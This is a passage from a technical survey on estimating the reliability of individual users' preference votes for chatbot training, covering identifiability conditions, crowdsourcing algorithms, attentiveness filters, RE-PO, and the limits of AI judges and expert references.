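Hui and Walter published this idea in 1980 for pairs of medical tests, and their version also lets error rates depend on which answer is right. Hanada and Futami apply it by sorting items into two groups according to a model's scores, which don't have to be accurate. But each user's error rates must be the same in both groups, and the estimates become unstable if A is right almost equally often in both. The six observed quantities are only just enough to determine the six unknowns, so none are left to test the assumptions.

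When each item has a single vote, the company can't learn anything about reliability from the votes unless it has a reference, meaning outside information to check them against. If the company shows the answers in random order, a perfect judge votes for the first answer half of the time, and so does someone who flips a coin. Likewise, an even split between two AI models could mean that the models are equally good or that the voters are careless.

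Scores from another model don't by themselves reveal a rater's accuracy if nobody knows how accurate the scores are. In an example from Hanada and Futami, the share of items on which the right answer is A rises with the score from 25% to 75%. A rater with 80% accuracy then votes for A on 35% of the items at the lowest score and 65% at the highest. A rater with 90% accuracy would vote for A at the same rates if the share rose from about 31% to 69%.

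Most chatbot feedback has one vote per item, and public datasets with more overlap are rare, even when the raters were recruited for the purpose. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked for preference datasets in which several identifiable people had judged the same items. PRISM, a collection of rated conversations, has only one participant per conversation. HelpSteer2 reports combined scores without identifying the raters. MultiPref meets both requirements, with judgments from two crowdworkers and two experts on each of 10,461 comparisons.

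A company might also have several votes per item but be unable to tell which came from the same person, for instance because it removes user IDs before analysis. It can then estimate only the average b across users. If a fresh pair of users judges each item, the average product of their votes is the square of the average b. If the pairs agree on 58% of items, the average product is 0.16, so the average b is 0.4 and the average accuracy is 70%. Everyone might be right 70% of the time, or 40% of users might always be right while the rest guess. The company couldn't distinguish these cases even with a hundred votes per item.

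Even estimating users' average reliability depends on there being a right answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous votes between two options reveal only what share of votes each option received. An even split could come from people guessing, from two groups with strong, opposite preferences, or from people who had no preference but had to choose.

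### The reversed solution

The products c_12, c_13 and c_23 stay the same if every b changes sign. A crowd that is right on 70% of items therefore produces the same votes as a crowd that is wrong on 70% of items, if every right answer is reversed for the second crowd. EM can converge to this reversed solution from a bad starting point. No number of votes rules it out, so the company has to assume something about its users.

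Shah and Zhou (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, list three assumptions that researchers commonly make: that every worker is at least 50% accurate, that the average worker is, or that one particular worker is. Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016), in *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling*, make the first and strictest assumption, citing evidence that paid crowdworkers at worst answer at random. Some anonymous users may vote for the worse answer on purpose, so it is safer to assume only that users are better than chance on average. Even that assumption can fail on a subject that misleads most people, and the model would then rate the few who know the subject as the least reliable.

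The average reliability also has to be clearly above chance. Bonald and Combes simulated 50 workers, each of whom answered about a quarter of 10,000 items. Two were right on 95% of their items and two were wrong on 95%, so telling which pair was reliable depended on the other 46, who were right on just over 51%. EM got 40.4% of the answers wrong, although it started from an analysis of the workers' agreement. Bonald and Combes's own method got 19.2% wrong, close to the 18.1% achievable with known reliabilities. When the 46 workers were right on about 58% of their items, both methods got about 13% wrong.

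### Who has to overlap with whom

The formula works even if the three users never all judge the same item. Two votes per item are enough, as long as each pair of users has judged some items in common.

Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion*, worked out the exact condition for the one-coin model. Draw a dot for each user and a line between any two users who share items. The reliabilities are identifiable, apart from the overall sign, if every connected group of dots contains a loop with an odd number of lines. A triangle is the smallest such loop. A loop of five users also works, because

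c_12 · c_34 · c_51 / (c_23 · c_45) = b_1²

Votes alone can't determine each user's accuracy if users 1 to 4 form a loop in which each shares items only with two neighbours. If every b is 0.5, the product for each neighbouring pair is 0.25. The products are also 0.25 if users 1 and 3 have b = 0.625 and users 2 and 4 have b = 0.4. The accuracies could therefore be 75% for everyone, or 81% for users 1 and 3 and 70% for users 2 and 4.

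A company could run into this problem by accident if it sends each user's comparison to one member of an internal review panel. Each item is then shared by one user and one reviewer, so every loop has an even number of lines, and the votes would fit equally well if the reviewers were somewhat better and the users somewhat worse. Giving some items to two reviewers who also share items with the same user would create a triangle. One triangle is enough to settle the reliabilities for the whole connected group, because once b_1 is known, the reliability of any user who shares items with user 1 follows by division. In practice, errors grow along a long chain of divisions, especially if it passes through someone who is close to guessing.

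The company can check this condition before fitting anything by colouring the users. It colours one user red, everyone who shares items with that user blue, their uncoloured neighbours red, and so on. If two users of the same colour share items, the group contains an odd loop and passes; otherwise it fails. Pairs with only a few common items should not count as connected, because their products are too noisy to be useful.

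If two groups of users, such as Spanish speakers and Korean speakers, have no items in common, the company must analyse each group separately. Right and wrong answers can be reversed in one group without affecting the other, so the company has to assume that users are better than chance in each group, not just overall. If the average accuracy is 80% in one group and 70% in the other, the first may have better judges or easier questions, and the company can't tell which without common items.

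Finding the right solution can be difficult even when the votes identify it. Shah and Zhou prove that, under two mild conditions, no convex objective, meaning one without misleading local solutions, can infer both the answers and the workers' abilities. The conditions are that an answer matching the inferred truth counts in the worker's favour and that the model includes workers who answer at random. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by first estimating only the reliabilities, from the products. Their objective isn't convex, but they prove that a step-by-step search reaches the correct values if the overlap condition holds and every user is better than chance. The proof assumes the products are exact. When they are noisy, the error in the result grows with the noise.

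### Separate error rates for each answer

The two-coin model has two accuracies for each user. If the company also doesn't know how often A is right, there are seven unknowns with three users. Three users can vote in eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1, so seven of the frequencies are independent. With two users, there are five unknowns but only three independent frequencies.

Hanada and Futami show how to calculate the seven unknowns when all three users' votes depend at least slightly on which answer is right. The pairwise correlations determine the users' reliabilities except for a common factor, which depends on how often A is right. The votes of all three users on the same items determine that factor. A company that decides at random which answer to call A, and shows every user the same order, knows that A is right half of the time, so it can estimate both accuracies for each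 user from pairs of users alone.

With more than two options, the general result comes from *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009), which builds on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. It requires three "views" of each item that are independent once the right answer is fixed and that each distinguish between the possible right answers. A view can be one user's answer or the combined answers of a group. If the views are single users, it is enough that all three confusion matrices are invertible, which means that no right answer's mix of responses is a weighted combination of the others' mixes. The three views then determine all the error rates and the share of each right answer, except that the names of the options can be swapped, as in the reversed solution with two options. For some larger models, Allman and colleagues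 prove a weaker property, generic identifiability, which allows exceptions, but randomly drawn error rates have zero probability of being one.

Counting unknowns isn't always a reliable test of whether the votes can determine users' error rates. Suppose the truth can be "A is better", "B is better" or "equally good", but users have only two buttons. With four users per item there are 14 unknowns and 15 independent frequencies, yet Allman and colleagues cite a result by Goodman showing that infinitely many sets of error rates fit equally well in a model of this form. A tie button would give each user three possible answers, and three users would then be enough if their confusion matrices were invertible.

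It is much harder to find three users who judged the same item than two. If each user judges a random 1% of the items, a given pair has one item in 10,000 in common and a given trio has one in a million. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, therefore developed a method that needs only pairs. It starts from a table of how often user j answers l while user m answers l′. Under the Dawid-Skene model,

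frequency of (l, l′) = sum over k of ρ(k) · π_j(k, l) · π_m(k, l′)

where ρ(k) is the share of items whose right answer is k, and the π's are the users' error rates. In general, many different sets of error rates produce the same tables. The method adds a condition that removes the ambiguity: for each option k, user j must share items with someone who almost never answers k unless k is right. Whenever that person answers k, the company can treat k as the right answer, and user j's responses on those items directly show π_j(k, l).

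The company doesn't have to know who these near-experts are. User j's responses reflect a single right answer on items where a near-expert for k answered k, and a blend of several on other sets of items, so the algorithm looks for the most extreme mixes of responses. With two options and a balanced set of items, one user who is right 95% of the time nearly meets the condition for both options. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest assigning items so that every pair of annotators shares some, which ensures that everyone overlaps with the best annotator. They also offer a slower algorithm for crowds without a highly reliable member.

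### When each user casts only a few votes

Even when a user's reliability is statistically identifiable, it may still be impossible to estimate from the votes a company has. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) studies this problem for workers who are "neither persistent nor identifiable". A worker completes one batch of items and may never return, so the company can't build a record of good workers. It can only compare the votes in a batch with other workers' votes on the same items.

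This is closer to anonymous feedback than most work on crowdsourcing, but the company still has more control over workers than it would over users. It decides which items go into each batch, gives every item to l workers, and gives every worker r items. The analysis also uses q, the average of b_j² across workers. A crowd has q = 0.3 if everyone is right on 77% of items, or if 30% of workers are always right and the rest guess at random.

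The algorithm resembles EM. It gives each worker a random starting weight around 1. It then adds up the weighted votes on each item, recalculates each worker's weight from how well their votes match those totals, and repeats both steps. When it calculates the weight of a worker's vote on one item, it uses only that worker's other items, and it leaves the worker's own votes out of the totals. Otherwise workers would gain weight by agreeing with themselves.

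Karger and colleagues prove a limit on the share of wrong answers when there are very many items, the batches are random, and workers are better than chance on average. It also requires

q² · (l − 1) · (r − 1) > 1

A worker's vote can be checked against the l − 1 other votes on the same item, and the workers who cast them can each be checked on r − 1 other items. One round of the algorithm therefore draws on (l − 1)(r − 1) further votes. In each round, the signal grows by a factor of q(l − 1)(r − 1), while the noise grows only by the square root of (l − 1)(r − 1). The signal grows faster than the noise exactly when the condition holds.

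With q = 0.3 and three votes per item, five votes per worker are too few (0.09 × 2 × 4 = 0.72), but ten are enough (0.09 × 2 × 9 = 1.62). With one vote per item, l − 1 is zero, so the condition fails however many votes each worker casts. It also fails if each worker votes only once. The table shows the smallest number of votes per worker that meets the condition.

| Crowd | 2 votes per item | 3 votes per item | 5 votes per item | 10 votes per item |
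|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 (for example, all 85% accurate) | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| q = 0.3 (all 77% accurate) | 13 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| q = 0.1 (all 66% accurate) | 102 | 52 | 27 | 13 |

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee good answers. The bound on the error rate is useful only if it is below 50%, the rate for a coin flip, and that also requires l · q to exceed about 4.2. With q = 0.3, each item needs at least 14 votes. With three votes per item and ten per worker, the bound is about 95%, though the algorithm may do much better in practice.

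In simulations below the threshold, Karger and colleagues found that repeating the steps made the answers worse, so it was best to stop after one round, which gives roughly the same result as a majority vote. EM behaved similarly, so the problem doesn't seem specific to their algorithm, though this is an observation rather than a proof.

They also tested the threshold on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where 28 paid workers judged which of two colours was closer to a third. Every worker judged all 50 items, and the researchers then discarded votes at random to simulate smaller samples. They estimated q at about 0.175, which gives a predicted threshold of about five votes per item. The threshold in the data was about eight.

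A company can roughly estimate q before fitting a model. If randomly paired users agree on 58% of items, the average b is 0.4, as in the calculation for votes without accounts. Assuming no user is worse than chance, q is then between 0.16 (if all users are equally good) and 0.4 (if some are perfect and the rest guess). With three votes per item and ten per user, q²(l − 1)(r − 1) would be between 0.46 and 2.88. The threshold falls within that range, so the company couldn't tell whether weighting was worth trying. With 30 votes per user, the value would be at least 1.48, which is above the threshold.

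Some errors would remain even if the company knew everyone's reliability. If 30% of workers are perfect and the others guess, the chance that all three voters on an item are guessing is 0.7³, or about 34%. Half of those items end up with the wrong answer, so no method can get the error rate below 17%. With one vote per item, the minimum is 35%. Karger and colleagues prove that for a given q and l votes per item, the worst-case error rate is at least ½(1 − q)^l. They also show that the number of votes per item needed to reach a target error rate is proportional to 1/q with their algorithm, but up to 1/q² with majority voting, so weighting helps most in a weak crowd.

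Shah and colleagues later proved that the worst-case error can't fall faster than 1/l, even when each worker's accuracy is known. They weight every wrong answer by the workers' average b², so items that nobody can judge count for little. Karger and colleagues found a faster improvement because they held q fixed. In the worst case here, the crowd's q is around 1/l, so it shrinks as l grows. *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing* (2018) gives a lower limit on the error that holds for any inference method and also applies to workers with full confusion matrices.

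Bonald and Combes prove a limit for the reliabilities themselves. Suppose each worker answers a random share α of the items, and the company wants every b to within ε. The number of items must then grow roughly in proportion to

1 / (α² · s² · ε²)

Here s is the strength of the check on the worker who is hardest to check. The strength of the check on any worker is the largest absolute value of b_i · b_j among pairs of other workers. Halving everyone's b divides s by four, which multiplies the number of items needed by about 16. Halving the share of items that each worker answers multiplies the number needed by four, because both workers in a pair must answer the same item.

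In their tests on six datasets from paid crowdsourcing, Bonald and Combes removed every worker with fewer than ten labels. Without this step, none of the methods they tried consistently matched a majority vote. Even with it, their own method clearly beat a majority vote on only two datasets, reducing the error rate from 14% to 3% on one and from 24% to 18% on the other. On a third, RTE, it raised the error rate from 10% to 38%, although the average worker there had labelled 49 items.

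The table summarises what a company can estimate from different patterns of votes if users err independently and are better than chance on average.

| Pattern of votes | What the votes can reveal |
|---|---|
| One vote per item | Nothing about reliability without a reference |
| Several votes per item, but no link between one person's votes | The average reliability, but nobody's individual reliability |
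| The same two users on many items | The product b_1 · b_2, and a minimum for each user |
| The same two users on two groups of items, with A right more often in one | Both users' reliabilities, if their error rates are the same in both groups |
| Pairs of users linked by a loop of odd length | Each user's reliability in the one-coin model |
| Three users on the same items | Each user's separate error rates, and how often each answer is right |
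| Several groups with no items in common | Reliabilities within each group, but no safe comparison between groups |
| Enough overlap, but q²(l − 1)(r − 1) below 1 | In simulations, answers no better than a majority vote |

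## Adding a reference when each answer has a single judge

Most users vote on answers that nobody else has judged, so the company needs a reference to check their votes against. It could use a known difference in quality between two AI models, the predictions of the model it is training, or the verdicts of experts or an AI judge.

### A known gap between two models

When a company collects comparisons, the same model usually writes both answers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking them from two different models, A and B, where A is better on average. A user who reads the answers should then choose A's more often, while a user who clicks at random chooses each model half of the time. The company can learn something about a user this way without knowing which answer was better in any particular comparison. In their model,

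P(user j votes for A) = 1/2 + η_j · (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which careful judges prefer A's answer. The attentiveness η_j is the share of votes that user j casts with care instead of at random. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user votes for A 74% of the time, and a user with η = 0.2 does so 54.8% of the time.

With enough votes from one user, the company could solve this formula for η_j directly. Most users cast few votes, so Cai and Li use EM to estimate how attentiveness varies across all users, which helps to interpret each short record. In the simplest version, a share λ of users are attentive, with η = η_H, and the rest are casual, with η = η_L. Let a_j be the number of votes for A among user j's n_j votes, and g_j the probability that j is attentive. Write s_H and s_L for the two types' chances of voting for A. Then

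E-step: g_j = H_j / (H_j + L_j), where H_j = λ · s_H^(a_j) · (1 − s_H)^(n_j − a_j) and L_j = (1 − λ) · s_L^(a_j) · (1 − s_L)^(n_j − a_j)

M-step: η_H = (sum of g_j · (2a_j − n_j)) / ((2μ − 1) · sum of g_j · n_j)

The update for η_L uses 1 − g_j in place of g_j, and the new λ is the average of g_j. In another version, attentiveness can take any value between 0 and 1 and follows a Beta distribution. After the fit, a filter keeps the users whose attentiveness exceeds a chosen level with high probability, such as 95%, and discards all votes from the others.

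How well this works depends on the number of votes. The table compares a careful user (η = 1) with a careless one (η = 0.2) when μ is 0.74.

| | After 5 votes | After 50 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected votes for A, careful user | 3.7 | 37 |
| Expected votes for A, careless user | 2.7 | 27.4 |
| Chance that the careful user has more votes for A | 63% | 97% |
| Chance of a tie | 21% | 1% |
| Chance that the careless user has more | 16% | 2% |

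If half of all users are careful and half are careless, someone who chose A in all five votes has an 82% chance of being careful. A filter that requires 95% would therefore accept nobody after five votes. After 50 votes, it would accept users who chose A at least 36 times, which includes about 69% of the careful users and about 1% of the careless ones.

Fifty votes is a lot for one user. At the rate Han and colleagues found for hearts at Meta, a user would have to read 50,000 answers to leave that many, although people may respond more often when a chatbot shows them two answers and asks them to choose. A smaller gap between the models requires even more votes, because the number needed is proportional to 1/(μ − 1/2)². It is about six times as high when μ is 0.6 as when μ is 0.74.

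### When the win rate is unknown

The formula contains only the product of η_j and μ − 1/2, so the votes alone can't determine either factor. Cai and Li give the example of a user who votes for A 60% of the time. This user could be fully attentive with a win rate of 0.6, or have an attentiveness of 0.2 with a win rate of 1.

If all users draw their prompts from the same mix of topics, they share one μ, and the company can still rank them, because a more attentive user votes for A more often for any μ above 0.5. The company can therefore keep the top 80% of users without knowing μ. In a simulation, Cai and Li found that their method identified the more attentive half of users about equally well whether they gave it the true μ or only a rough prior. Accuracy depended much more on the true value of μ, rising steadily as μ increased from 0.6 to 0.9.

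The company does need μ to decide how many users to drop, since a ranking looks the same whether nearly everyone is careful or hardly anyone is. Cai and Li suggest that experts label a few dozen comparisons. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of a preference share estimated from m independent labels. For the win rate, this is μ(1 − μ)/m. With 30 labels and a true win rate of 0.74, the standard error is 8 percentage points. An estimate one standard error too low, at 0.66, would make every estimated attentiveness 1.5 times what it should be.

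Cai and Li prove that EM recovers the distribution of attentiveness as the numbers of users and votes grow, if all users share a known μ. They extend the proof to an unknown μ by assuming a shape for the distribution. A wrong μ stretches or squeezes the estimated distribution, and a stretched Beta distribution is no longer Beta, so the wrong μ fits the votes less well. Nobody knows the shape of the distribution for real users, so a few hundred expert labels seem a safer basis for estimating μ.

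### Filtering simulated users

Cai and Li tested the filter on 400 simulated users with about 50 votes each. A reward model served as the careful judge. Each simulated user followed its verdict with probability η_j and otherwise voted at random, so η_j here equals the rescaled accuracy b_j. Average attentiveness was 0.75. Cai and Li then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO, either on all the votes or only on votes from the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original, according to the same reward model. The last column shows the result of filtering by the users' true attentiveness.

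| Models that wrote the answers | μ | All users | Estimated attentiveness | True attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.5 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The filter made no difference when the same model wrote both answers, as the formula predicts. When the two models were unequal, filtering raised the win rate by 1 to 8 percentage points across eight set-ups with different prompts, trained models and distributions of attentiveness. Keeping 80% of users worked best when most were attentive, and a stricter filter did better when more of them were careless.

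We can learn little about the value of users from the row with μ = 0.98. Someone who always picked Qwen 7B as the winner would have been right 98% of the time, whereas the average simulated user was right 87.5% of the time. Cai and Li don't report a model trained on labels that always pick Qwen 7B. With μ = 0.74, the users are clearly more accurate than a guess based on the win rate alone, so the gain from 60% to 64% is better evidence for the filter, though only for users who behave exactly as the formula assumes.

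A company that adopts this method also has to show users answers from a weaker model. A wide gap in quality between the two models makes careless users easier to spot, but Cai and Li cite earlier work in which DPO performed worse when the rejected answers were much worse than the preferred ones.

### A careful coder who looks careless

The ranking of users breaks down if they ask about different things. Suppose A wins 74% of comparisons on most topics, but the two models are equally good at code. A programmer who asks about code four times out of five and reads every answer with full care will vote for A with probability

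0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.548

This is the same rate as the careless user with η = 0.2. More votes don't help tell the two apart, because both records converge to 54.8%. If B wins 60% of the comparisons on code, the programmer votes for A only 46.8% of the time and ranks below someone who clicks at random. The filter would then remove votes on code from the people best able to judge it.

Cai and Li discuss three remedies. The company can sort users into groups with similar prompts and estimate a separate μ for each group. They tried this on 5,000 simulated users in two groups, with win rates of 0.6 and 0.9. They gave the algorithm each user's group, and its estimates moved from a starting value of 0.51 towards the true win rates. Alternatively, a reward model can estimate each user's own μ_j from the comparisons that the user judged. Its errors on single comparisons partly cancel out in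 the average. The company can also give each user a prior for μ_j, which would be wide for topics on which the reward model is less reliable.

These remedies keep the programmer from being misjudged, but they don't add evidence about the programmer's attentiveness. With the correct μ_j of 0.548, the standard error of the programmer's estimated attentiveness after 50 votes is about 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. To learn as much about the programmer as about a user with μ_j = 0.74, the company would need roughly 25 times as many votes. A better option is to choose a pair of models that clearly differ in how well they code.

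### Checking votes against the model in training

A win rate checks users only on average, whereas a model that scores answers can check each vote. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the language model in training for this purpose. Let m_i be the probability, according to the model, that the answer the user chose in comparison i is the better one. With DPO, this is σ(h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)), the quantity inside the logarithm of the loss. The method alternates between two steps:

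E-step: w_i = m_i · p_j / ( m_i · p_j + (1 − m_i) · (1 − p_j) )

M-step: p_j = the average of w_i over user j's votes, and the model trains on the loss −[ w_i · log m_i + (1 − w_i) · log(1 − m_i) ]

The weight w_i is the probability that the vote was right, given the user's record and the model's prediction. If the model gives the chosen answer a 90% chance and the user's accuracy p_j is 0.8, w_i is 0.97. The researchers update p_j after each batch rather than after a full pass through the data, moving it a tenth of the way towards the average weight of that user's votes in the batch.

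DPO starts with the model identical to its reference copy, so every m_i is 0.5 and every w_i equals p_j. With the recommended starting accuracy of 0.9, training at first treats each vote as 90% likely to be right. As the model learns from all the votes, it begins to predict which answer people will prefer, and training gives less weight to votes that contradict those predictions. In effect, the method checks a vote against other users' votes on similar answers, because no one else has voted on the same answer.

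Cao and colleagues prove that the estimate of p_j converges to the user's true accuracy from any starting value between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes unlimited votes and a perfectly calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match the true preferences, and the model must not be undecided about every comparison. To see why calibration matters, take a set of comparisons in which the model gives answer A a probability m of being better. The chance that user j votes for A is then

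m · p_j + (1 − m) · (1 − p_j) = 1/2 + b_j · (m − 1/2)

This is Cai and Li's formula with m in place of the win rate, and it has the same ambiguity. Suppose the model gives A a 90% chance in each of these comparisons and a user chooses A in 74% of them. The user's accuracy is 80% if the model's figure is correct, but 100% if the model is overconfident and the true figure is 74%.

An overconfident model thus makes users look worse than they are, and a mistaken one can turn a good user into a bad one. Suppose the model puts 0.9 on the wrong answer and a user with an accuracy of 0.8 picks the right one. The vote's weight is

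w = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

The method therefore treats the vote as more likely wrong than right. The vote still pulls the model towards the right answer, because the model now gives that answer a probability of 0.1 and the loss is lowest at 0.31. But the strength of the pull is only 0.21, compared with 0.9 under ordinary DPO.

The damage grows if the user keeps voting on such questions. Suppose a specialist is always right about a subject on which the model is always wrong in this way. If the model's judgments don't change in the meantime, the M-step lowers the specialist's estimated accuracy, p_j, from 0.8 to 0.31, and the next round lowers it to 0.05. Once p_j is below 0.5, each of the specialist's votes pushes the model away from the answer they chose. Cao and colleagues warn that the method might fail if it starts from a badly misaligned model. They didn't see this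 in their experiments, which mostly started from models that other developers had already trained to follow instructions well.

A reliability of this kind is best read as measuring agreement with the model. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising emotions, also fits annotators' reliabilities together with the scores of the items they compared. Its documentation describes the result as a model estimate rather than an independent measure of accuracy.

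### What RE-PO gained

The main experiments used two preference datasets that don't identify annotators, so Cao and colleagues treated all the votes as coming from one virtual annotator with a single accuracy. They measured success with AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, and they corrected the win rates for the judge's bias toward long answers. Adding RE-PO to DPO raised the win rate of Mistral-7B from 28.5% to 35.5% and that of Llama-3-8B from 40.8% to 44.1%. They also added RE-PO to three other training methods, and it improved on the plain version in all eight combinations of method and model. In two of the eight, label smoothing, which treats every vote as slightly uncertain, did better than RE-PO.

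The largest gain may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers tested several settings and used the best ones for their main results. With a starting accuracy of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 instead of 0.9, Mistral's win rate was about 31%, only two or three percentage points above DPO's.

There was only one "user", so these gains come from doubting individual votes rather than from telling good users from bad ones. A company could do the same even if it can't link a person's votes. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) takes this approach explicitly, giving each comparison its own reliability without identifying users. Because it has as many weights as comparisons, it has to assume that most comparisons are reliable and that the minority that don't fit are wrong.

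Cao and colleagues did estimate a separate reliability for each annotator on MultiPref, a dataset of judgments by crowdworkers and experts. The training data came from 227 people, who made about 180 judgments each on average. Adding RE-PO to DPO raised the win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama and from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral. The differences were similar with another AI judge. Most annotators had an estimated reliability near 1, while a smaller group had clearly lower values.

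The researchers didn't compare the estimates with an outside measure of accuracy, so these results don't show that the low-rated annotators were careless. They also didn't report a run on MultiPref with one reliability shared by all annotators. The gains of 4.4 and 3.0 points are no larger overall than those with the virtual annotator, so the separate reliabilities may have contributed little. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead estimates annotators' reliabilities before training begins.

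In a further test, the researchers could check their estimates because they took GPT-4o's preferences as the truth. They reversed a growing share of the votes in copies of a dataset and trained a small Qwen model. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones with either one or two simulated annotators. But each annotator had a whole dataset of votes, far more than any end user casts. The added errors were also synthetic noise, which a model can detect because it contradicts the pattern in the remaining votes. The test doesn't cover a specialist who disagrees with the model about one subject.

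### Expert labels and test questions

Experts can provide a reference that doesn't depend on the model. The test questions used in paid rating tasks are one option, but Cai and Li consider them unsuitable for chatbot users, who choose their own prompts. People might also answer obvious test questions more carefully than they rate answers in their own conversations.

Alternatively, experts can check votes that users have already cast. This takes none of the users' time, but for each check an expert has to understand a user's question and guess what the user wanted. The number of expert labels needed depends mainly on what the company wants to know. The table shows this number for a standard error of 5 percentage points, assuming accuracies near 75%, a win rate near 0.74 and experts who are always right.

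| Quantity | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|
| The win rate μ between two models | about 77 |
| The average accuracy of all users | 75 |
| The average accuracy of users in each of 20 topics | 1,500 |
| The accuracy of each of 10,000 users | 750,000 |

The last row also requires 75 votes from every user. The company would then have 750,000 expert judgments and could train on those directly, so checking users individually makes sense only for people who vote a great deal. Fewer checks per user can still help when combined with another method, as a few known answers per rater did for Crowd-BT.

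Experts make mistakes too. If an expert is right 90% of the time and errs independently of the user, a user who is right 80% of the time agrees with the expert on only 74% of comparisons. The company can correct for this if it knows the expert's accuracy, which it can estimate by having several experts judge the same items.

### AI judges

An AI judge can read every comparison for a tiny fraction of an expert's fee, and the company can ask several judges at once, though this adds less information than asking the same number of people. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compares AI judges with pools of 100 human labels per item. In the three cases it reports, 32 AI judges provided about as much information as 4.2 to 6.5 human labels, presumably because the judges tend to make the same errors.

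A judge's accuracy also varies with the question. Suppose it is right on 90% of ordinary comparisons and 60% of difficult ones, and its errors are independent of the users'. A user who is right 80% of the time will agree with the judge on 74% of ordinary comparisons and 56% of difficult ones. If the company assumes that the judge is 90% accurate everywhere, and this user asks only difficult questions, it will estimate the user's accuracy at 57.5%. As with the programmer, the check is least reliable for the users whose votes the company could learn most from.

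*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) provides evidence that this problem is real, though it studies written complaints rather than votes. In one experiment, a language model inserted a mistake into good answers to 500 hard prompts, for example by reversing a condition in a piece of code. It did this in four ways for each prompt and wrote a complaint explaining how to fix the mistake. The other experiment used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. A model had first removed complaints that reflected only one user's wishes, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe.

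The researchers asked a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) to improve each answer, once with the complaint and once without it. Then they selected the cases where only the version written with the complaint fixed the problem, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between the two versions.

| Answers and improving model | Fixed without complaint | Fixed with complaint | Judge chose the fixed answer |
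|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted mistakes, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Inserted mistakes, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Real conversations, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |
| Real conversations, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |

The complaints clearly helped, yet the judge often failed to recognise the improvement. It could also declare a tie, so 34% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. The judge did better on the small model's answers to the first set, probably because Gemini 3.1 Pro could easily detect the mistakes Qwen3-8B made.

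A further test supports that explanation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of answers by the small model. In each pair, only one answer fixed the inserted mistake. Gemini was worse at judging when it had needed the complaint to fix the mistake, choosing correctly in 72.2% of cases, compared with 87.7% when it had been able to fix the mistake without help.

The figures for real conversations are less certain than those for inserted mistakes. An AI model that could see the complaint judged whether each answer was fixed. Its judgments matched those of human annotators well for the inserted mistakes (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly for the real conversations (0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues nevertheless think automatic judging explains why Liu and colleagues found so little benefit in users' complaints.

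A vote carries much less information than a complaint that explains how to fix an answer. The study's nearest equivalent to a thumbs-down is a message saying only that the answer is wrong. On a subset of the inserted mistakes, such messages raised the large model's rate of successful fixes by 3.4 percentage points and the small model's by 10.3. These messages were always justified because the model that inserted the mistakes also wrote them, whereas a real thumbs-down may be unjustified.

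If votes behave like complaints, an AI reference is most reliable on comparisons that the model could have judged without users. When a user notices something the model missed, the reference will tend to count the vote as an error. This is a particular problem for RE-PO, because it lets the model overrule individual votes. Using the reference only to set one overall weight per user does less harm, because a few wrong judgments hardly change the average for someone with many votes.

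An AI judge is therefore better suited to detecting carelessness than to measuring expertise. The company could use it only for the kinds of comparison where experts have found it almost always right, such as those in which one answer ignores the question. People who vote without reading will fail on these as often as on any others, so their results are some evidence of how reliable their other votes are. These comparisons don't test whether a careful reader understands code. When such a reader disagrees with the judge about a difficult answer, the company can keep the vote at full weight and send a sample of these disagreements to experts.

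## Separating mistakes from different values

An expert who reviews such a disagreement may find that the user made no mistake but wanted a different kind of answer. The models described so far assume that every comparison has one right answer, or that all users share one set of scores, so a user who consistently disagrees with the rest looks incompetent or hostile.

Suppose half of a company's comparisons depend on facts, and everyone judges those correctly 90% of the time. The other half depend on taste, and most users always prefer the tactful answer while a minority always prefers the blunt one. If many users judge each comparison, the Dawid-Skene model takes the majority's choice as the right answer on matters of taste. It therefore counts minority users as right on 90% of the factual comparisons and none of the taste comparisons, and estimates their accuracy at 0.45, compared with 0.95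 for majority users.

Log-odds weighting gives a minority user's vote a weight of −0.20 and a majority user's vote a weight of 2.94. The minority's factual votes are 90% correct, yet each one counts slightly against the answer it supports. Suppose two minority users choose A in a factual comparison and one majority user chooses B. All three are equally good at facts, so the odds are 9 to 1 that A is right, but the model calculates odds of 28 to 1 in favour of B.

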